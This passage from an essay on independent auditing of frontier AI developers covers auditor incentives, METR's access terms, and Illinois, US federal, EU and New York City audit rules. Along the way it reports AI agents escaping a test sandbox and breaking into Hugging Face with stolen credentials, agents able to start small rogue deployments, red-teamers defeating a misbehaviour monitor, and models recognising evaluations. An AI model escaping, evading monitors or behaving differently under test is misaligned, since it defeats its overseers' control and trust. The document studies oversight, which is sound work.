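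Because the contracts are confidential, outsiders can't check whether evaluators that report serious faults get less work afterwards. Some developers' reports don't name the evaluators they used. Competitors have occasionally evaluated each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their systems. A rival has the expertise and no wish to flatter, but it may expect the same treatment when its own systems are assessed.

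Developers have their own reasons to invite outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, treats it mainly as a supplement to a company's own testing, to confirm the company's results or provide expertise that its staff lack. That fits the government institutes' record well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do more, including checking whether the company is telling the truth.

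### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To meet it, a company has to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The certificate comes from a certification body that the company hires, not from ISO. The certification body reads documents, interviews staff and decides whether the company's procedures meet the standard and whether people follow them.

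A certificate is therefore evidence that the part of the business it covers has an organised process. It does not show that any particular model is safe, because the certifier does not have to test whether a model will help someone build a weapon or deceive its users. The company also has considerable freedom to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose two certified companies find that their new models are good at breaking into computer networks. Both could keep their certificates even if one holds its model back while the other records the risk, has a manager accept it and releases the model.

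Management-system certificates are also limited because they normally last three years, with shorter annual audits in between, while developers change their models much more often. In September 2026 alone, the nonprofit METR published evaluations of two new Anthropic models, according to its *Updates*.

Certifiers also compete for clients, who may want the certificate more than the audit. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission accused ControlScan, which sold privacy and security seals to websites, of awarding some seals with little or no verification, and the company settled. The case is a warning about badges in general, but it isn't evidence of how carefully today's certifiers work. ControlScan's seals were its own product, while ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers work to a published standard and can seek accreditation.

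### An evaluator that does not charge

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. It publishes more about its terms than most evaluators do. Its funding comes mainly from donations, including from the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts substantial free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, so no developer could easily force it to close.

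METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. Barnes also listed free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives, which is harder to remove because METR needs access to the models it studies.

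In the honest-reporting condition, V for METR is mostly future access, and q is the chance that a harsh finding ends it. METR concedes that this affects its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which let METR test its most capable internal models and see their unedited reasoning. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

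The four companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its confidential information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR explains that because it depends on good working relationships with developers, it let them withdraw silently, disputed relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

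METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. Letting companies withdraw silently is more worrying. If a company could read a draft of its own results and then withdraw without readers knowing, the companies that remained would tend to be those with the least to hide.

Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise a developer and still be invited back. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Five months later Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much more access. But by then Anthropic had publicly committed to outside assessment,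 and dropping its best-known critic would have looked bad. A developer that never invites METR attracts less attention than one that stops inviting it.

### From ten days to a desk in the office

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic changed several times in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for which it had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

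For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they call the review relatively lightweight and expected later work to have different terms.

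By then METR staff were already working inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic argues that evaluators need this access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It also thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

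### What Anthropic redacted

The first large test of this arrangement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, a developer may have less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour before the next model arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the question with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

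METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for these figures that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

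Anthropic said it redacted the information because publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to every competitor, and a faster race could make the risks worse. METR does not object to every redaction, and a year earlier it had found those in another Anthropic risk report justified on balance (METR, 2025).

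Because much of the evidence is redacted, outside experts cannot check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Another evaluator might have settled on 1.4 from the same data. Unless Anthropic shows the data to a second team for a back-check, the public has to trust METR's judgement.

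On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then, and that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration.

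*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

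Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which is the basis of the complaint. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission, which is a good reason to give evaluators confidential access even when they cannot publish everything they see.

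### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's staff, who know which documents exist and what the numbers mean. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

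In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Without giving details, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work requires a high degree of trust.

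Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained further. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

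The two accounts may overlap. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient. Public information doesn't establish which happened here, or whether the reason Korbak gave applied to the other two.

Whatever the reason, other employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. Someone who fears being fired will answer only the questions asked, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before the evaluation starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

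METR has continued to publish work involving OpenAI. On 22 October it released the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving AI. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI allowed these useful findings to be published, although the testing may have finished before the dismissals.

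### Four levels of assurance

A METR report can be based on a ten-day test or on eleven weeks inside the company, and a reader might give both equal weight. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Protection against error and deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Can find some mistakes but relies heavily on what the company says |
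| 2: moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, computing records, safety documents and staff in different departments | Can repeat some of the company's tests but is unlikely to uncover fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | Can find subtler mistakes and begin to address deliberate deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Designed to rule out significant deception |

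In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to become achievable within months, and thought levels 3 and 4 were not technically ready. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The levels measure how well the auditor knows the company, not how safe the company is, so a level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

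The higher levels also cover more of the company, because an accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. The best-known product may be well protected while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The developer may loosen a filter a week after the test, much as Australian builders changed the design after a surveyor had approved the drawings. Or a company may guard its public service but store the model where a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards.

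Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. METR has been more cautious about the word "audit". In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The eleven-week assessment of 2026 had some features of level 2, including long access, staff interviews and internal computing data, but it examined one question rather than Anthropic's safety practices as a whole.

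Many of the people behind the proposal would benefit if developers adopted it. The lead author works for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several others work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. METR's descriptions of its own contracts support much of the diagnosis, but their stake in the proposal is a reason to ask for evidence that level 2 audits find more real problems than level 1 audits. Nobody can show this until developers have been through enough audits at both levels.

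Even with more access, auditors would still need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. Cotra points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on a test of its behaviour may have learned to pass the test. A building inspector can compare the work with the building code, but an AI evaluator often has only the developer's own policy to check against, and a developer can fully comply with a weak policy.

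## What do AI laws say about choosing and paying the auditor?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and it lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The act sets some rules for the auditor's fee but almost none for how a developer picks, keeps or drops an auditor.

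### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the yearly audit to be "independent" but does not define the word. The duty begins in 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later.

Because the fee may not depend on the audit's results, a developer cannot promise a bonus for a clean report. It can still pay a flat fee and hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes the report. The ban on financial interests between developer and auditor would presumably exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban would exclude a consultancy that earns ten times the audit fee by advising the same developer, because the act does not define "financial interest".

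The act requires auditors to be competent, including having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, but frontier AI auditors do not. A column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complains that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

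Several technology trade groups opposed the bill on similar grounds, though Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop the missing methods. A legal duty should create demand for auditors, but the developers are the customers, so the methods that catch on may be those developers prefer.

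The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information from leaking, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers, which would make the audit hard to check later.

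The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name everyone involved and explain the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The report does not have to state the fee or the hours worked, so readers may struggle to judge how thorough the audit was.

The developer then receives the report and decides what to redact. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It publishes the redacted version with its own high-level summary and sends the same redacted version to the state. The act forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, which should discourage a developer from summarizing a critical report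 too favorably.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act again entitles them only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to hold full reports sometimes, but no clause lets officials demand one. The Attorney General could presumably seek the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

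### An audit against the developer's own promises

Under the act, the auditor checks compliance with only one section, which covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models and its public statements about risk. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would still look at incidents to some extent, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the act's obligations.

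The framework has to address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous and how it prevents the theft of unreleased models. The act does not define an unacceptable level of danger. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a second promises to consider such tests where appropriate. If the first developer skips one test, its auditor should report a deviation, but the second could skip them all and receive a report with no deviations.

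A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. If it expects to miss a commitment, it can weaken the commitment first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The NYU Stern Center found that several developers' frameworks already contain statements too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

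The centre still defends the modest scope of the audit, because experts have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe enough. If legislators had written a fixed test into law in 2026, it might have been out of date by 2028. An audit of promises can at least show whether a company does what it tells the public, and more specific promises make the audit more useful.

### What the act leaves out

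The act does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor or restrict the developer from replacing one. In the honest-reporting condition, q is high when an auditor expects to lose the client after a harsh report, and nothing in the act lowers it. The act also does not expressly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services, and such sales would raise V, the value of keeping the client.

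The developer could dismiss an auditor before the audit is finished without having to publish that auditor's findings, because its duty to publish begins when it receives the audit report. It would still need someone to complete that year's audit, but it would not have to tell the state that it had dismissed the first auditor or why.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. This is sensible because developers can then fix problems early. A trial would also show them how strict a firm is before they choose an auditor for their first public report, and the act does not require anyone to disclose a trial.

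The chance of catching a careless auditor, p, is probably low. Illinois does not license auditors, and the act does not provide for a second team to repeat any of the work. From 2029 the emergency management agency must report every year on safety incidents and may recommend changes to the law, but it has no duty to review audit quality.

The act penalizes only developers. An auditor that signs a false report could still face a claim for fraud or breach of contract under other laws, which the act leaves in place, and might lose its reputation. But auditors have no licence that could be revoked, and the act gives injured people no new right to sue. The fines are small even for developers. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the audit rule covers.

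An auditor who finds something alarming also has no clear way to tell the state. The report goes to the developer, which may have required the auditor to keep everything confidential. The act protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to officials, but it does not protect outside auditors who do the same.

### The audits that California and New York dropped

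California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does not require an audit. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also included annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

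According to the NYU Stern Center, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once contained an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but it too lost the requirement, during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

Both states instead rely mainly on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

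### Private verifiers with a public licence

Some proposals would let developers keep choosing their auditors but make the auditors answer to the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed an influential version called "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any firm that didn't achieve the outcomes.

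Hadfield and Clark hoped to bring private money and expertise into a field that changes too quickly for most public agencies. Their proposal depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. If a licensed firm lets too many factories pollute a river, officials can test the water, but a firm that approves a dangerous AI model may look successful for years because nothing terrible has happened yet.

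State legislators have tried milder versions. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. It did not pass that year. Virginia has enacted a law on "independent verification organizations", the usual American name for these licensed firms, but the law only directs officials to study whether such a system is feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

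DLA Piper was describing the Great American AI Act, a draft that a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives released for discussion in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a federal centre would license the verifiers. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, which could have included the Illinois audit requirement.

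### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of audit. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, in language close to the Illinois act's. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess them continuously, with a report at least every six months.

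| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers need one? | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| What does it test? | The act's safety section, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
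| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms |
| Does the auditor need a licence? | No | No | Yes |
| Are there limits on long terms or dismissal? | No | No | Not in the bill, though regulators could add them |
| Can the auditor sell other services? | Not clearly banned | Not clearly banned | Depends on future conflict-of-interest rules |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | No | No | Only if the government orders it |
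| What can the auditor lose under the law? | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Its licence |
| Who gets the full report? | The developer | The developer, then the Commerce Department | Both at the same time |

The licensed assessment would fill several of the gaps in the Illinois act. The government and the developer would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. A new official in the Commerce Department could order another assessment to validate the findings. But the bill does not require a different firm to do it, and a second assessment by the same firm would be a poor check on the first.

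The bill would also give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to pose an unacceptable risk, unless it had already reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Auditors in Illinois will not have that kind of influence over a release.

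But the standard is loose. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, especially for a model that might both speed up medical research and help someone make a pathogen. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. Developers could then choose the licensed firm whose methods suited them, much as car owners choose a lenient garage.

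The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that then caused a billion dollars of damage to computer networks but hurt nobody, the verifier would owe nothing. Without this protection, firms might refuse to do the work or be unable to insure it, but granting it would leave the government to do nearly all the disciplining through licences.

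Congress had not adopted any of this by the autumn. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, was still pressing for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

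Illinois would let a developer follow future federal rules instead of the state's if the emergency management agency decides that the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. The federal rules must include independent audits, so a law that required only disclosure would not qualify. Congress could still override the state act directly.

### Europe's notified bodies and outside evaluators

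The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with risky uses and for the general-purpose models behind many of them. Makers of some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The systems that need one are mainly AI built into products that already need such a certificate, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including recruitment software, may assess themselves.

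The company usually chooses and pays its notified body, but the EU limits its ability to shop around. When the company applies, it must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. A notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must inform the national authority. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability, and may not offer consultancy that would compromise their independence. The company can still pick a body with a lenient reputation from the start.

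The EU has postponed this part of the Act. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Notified bodies do not certify frontier models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and many have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how. Under the code, a developer should test such a model internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searches early and adequately, for example through a 20-business-day public call, and cannot find qualified evaluators.

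The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but a developer might also attract no suitable applicants because it offered a low fee or an impossible deadline. The exception's effect therefore depends largely on whether the European Commission questions how the developer searched. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the evaluators a developer chose may not be the only ones to examine its model.

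### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried compulsory AI audits in which the audited party chooses the auditor. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

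The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the company that sells the tool. The employer or the seller can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. The city does not license auditors.

The audit consists mainly of arithmetic. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants. The auditor divides the women's rate of 45% by the men's rate of 60% to get an "impact ratio" of 0.75, and makes similar comparisons by race and ethnicity. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although the number might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

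This gives employers a reason to avoid publishing anything. In 2024 Lucas Wright, a researcher at Cornell University, and colleagues reported that they had searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether an employer has ignored the law, decided that it does not apply or never used such a tool.

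The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, but a rejected applicant has little chance of knowing that software made the decision. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints. Its staff had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

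The Comptroller rechecked the regulator's work, and the results suggest that an employer who skipped the audit had little to fear. The fines were also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, though each day counts as a separate violation. Neither study tested whether the published audits were accurate, so New York's experience offers more evidence about employers avoiding audits than about auditors trying to please employers.

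Illinois will probably find it easier to detect a missing audit than a poor one. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an audit. They must file disclosure statements with the state from January 2027, and the emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone will be able to check whether each listed company has published an audit report. Checking whether the auditor did the work properly would require the confidential material the auditor saw, and the act gives only the developer's chosen auditor access to it.

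## Where does the comparison between buildings and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Writers who compare AI with buildings have tended to borrow the idea of a building code but leave out the market for inspectors. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of governance practices, describes a "building code" for AI, under which an authority would check that a system met compulsory rules before anyone could sell it. *Building Code*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, suggests that developers might also have to comply before they could get liability insurance. It warns that the rules may take a long time to enact and that products have to wait for approval, drawbacks that builders would recognise.

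Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* argues that AI developers now certify their own work, as American builders largely did until disasters such as the Chicago fire of 1871. Forum AI, which works on AI evaluation and would benefit from more of it, wants private certifiers to inspect AI systems because it thinks governments move too slowly. It says these certifiers must have no financial stake in the outcome. The paper makes a good case against self-certification, but it overlooks certifiers' hope of being hired again, which caused problems for private inspection in Australia and England.

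### What carries over from buildings

Buildings and AI systems can both have hidden defects, but the problem is worse in AI. A builder who leaves a gap around a pipe can easily know it is there, while a developer may be unaware of a dangerous ability in its own model. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety even when the auditor is honest, and skill matters more in auditing AI than in inspecting buildings.

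Both industries can also harm people who had no say in choosing the inspector. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) discusses Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product tester whose mark is trusted even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want an honest test. But an AI model that attacks a company's computers may hurt neither its developer nor the customer using it. Flats fall in between, since their buyers live with any defects but buy after the inspection.

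Both industries also face pressure to finish on time. A developer of flats pays interest on its loan until residents move in, and an AI developer may lose customers to a rival that releases first. According to Brundage and colleagues, this competition can lead AI companies to press their own safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Outside evaluators often get only days, and rarely more than a few weeks, and the AI developer does not have to wait for them to finish.

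The shortage of expertise may be more severe in AI. England has thousands of building inspectors, though still too few. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Many of the other people with the right skills work for developers. An evaluator's employees may hope to work for a developer one day, which could give them a personal reason to avoid a quarrel even if the evaluator takes no money from developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction.

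### Few clients, and each one valuable

An ordinary building certifier that loses a client can find another, but a firm that audits only frontier developers may have four or five possible clients in total. V in the honest-reporting condition, pL ≥ qV, is therefore much larger for the AI auditor.

Suppose an AI auditor expects $5 million in profit from a developer's future business. As in the earlier building example, a false pass has a 2% chance of bringing a penalty, and an honest fail has a 40% chance of losing the client. An honest fail then costs the auditor $2 million on average, and a false pass would cost as much only if the penalty were $100 million. For the building certifier, whose client was worth $30,000, the equivalent penalty was $600,000. Both penalties are twenty times the value of the client, but a specialist audit firm is unlikely to have $100 million to lose.

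Other developers may also hear that the auditor is strict. If the auditor has three other clients worth the same amount, and one harsh report makes each 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected cost of honesty rises to $3.5 million and the necessary penalty to $175 million.

The shortage of auditors has the opposite effect for now. A developer that dismisses a strict auditor may struggle to find a competent replacement, which keeps q down, as it does in a town with one vehicle inspection station. But nearly everyone who wants AI audits also wants more auditors. In Chile, most of the harm from competition came when the second station opened. The same could happen in AI auditing as the market grows, so the behaviour of today's few evaluators is weak evidence of how evaluators would behave in a larger market.

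### An unfinished code and a changing product

AI auditors still have no equivalent of the building code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its member companies do and says that prescribed standards do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues found that organisations disagree about which abilities count as dangerous, and that evaluators often don't state what separates a pass from a fail. In Europe, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) expected the AI Act's obligations to arrive before the technical standards, and codes that are not legally binding to fill the gap.

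Letting clients choose their auditors does more harm when standards are unsettled, because clients have more room to shop for an auditor who is honest but lenient. It also matters who writes the standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that external audits need credible standards and that industry-led standards lack credibility.

Buildings and AI differ only in degree. In the 1990s, New Zealand's building inspectors had no measurable test for leaks either. Building rules work best for familiar methods, and every frontier model is new in some respect.

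AI systems change after an audit. A developer may retrain a model, alter the software around it or make it cheaper to run. Brundage and colleagues report that such changes often reach users before outside evaluators can examine them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Buildings change too, as Grenfell Tower did when it was given new cladding, but a refurbishment takes months and needs its own approval.

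Building regulation has one useful precedent for auditing AI again after it changes, since inspectors return to check fire safety systems. Commercial Observer's *It’s Time to Treat New York’s AI Building Systems the Same as Fire Systems*, an opinion article in the property press, proposes similar outside audits of high-risk AI in buildings, such as software that controls doors by recognising faces. Auditors would check these systems before anyone moved in and again after major updates. For a frontier model, it is hard to decide which updates are major, because a small change can have effects that the developer did not expect.

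### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a wall, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that one model, tested before release, had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening.

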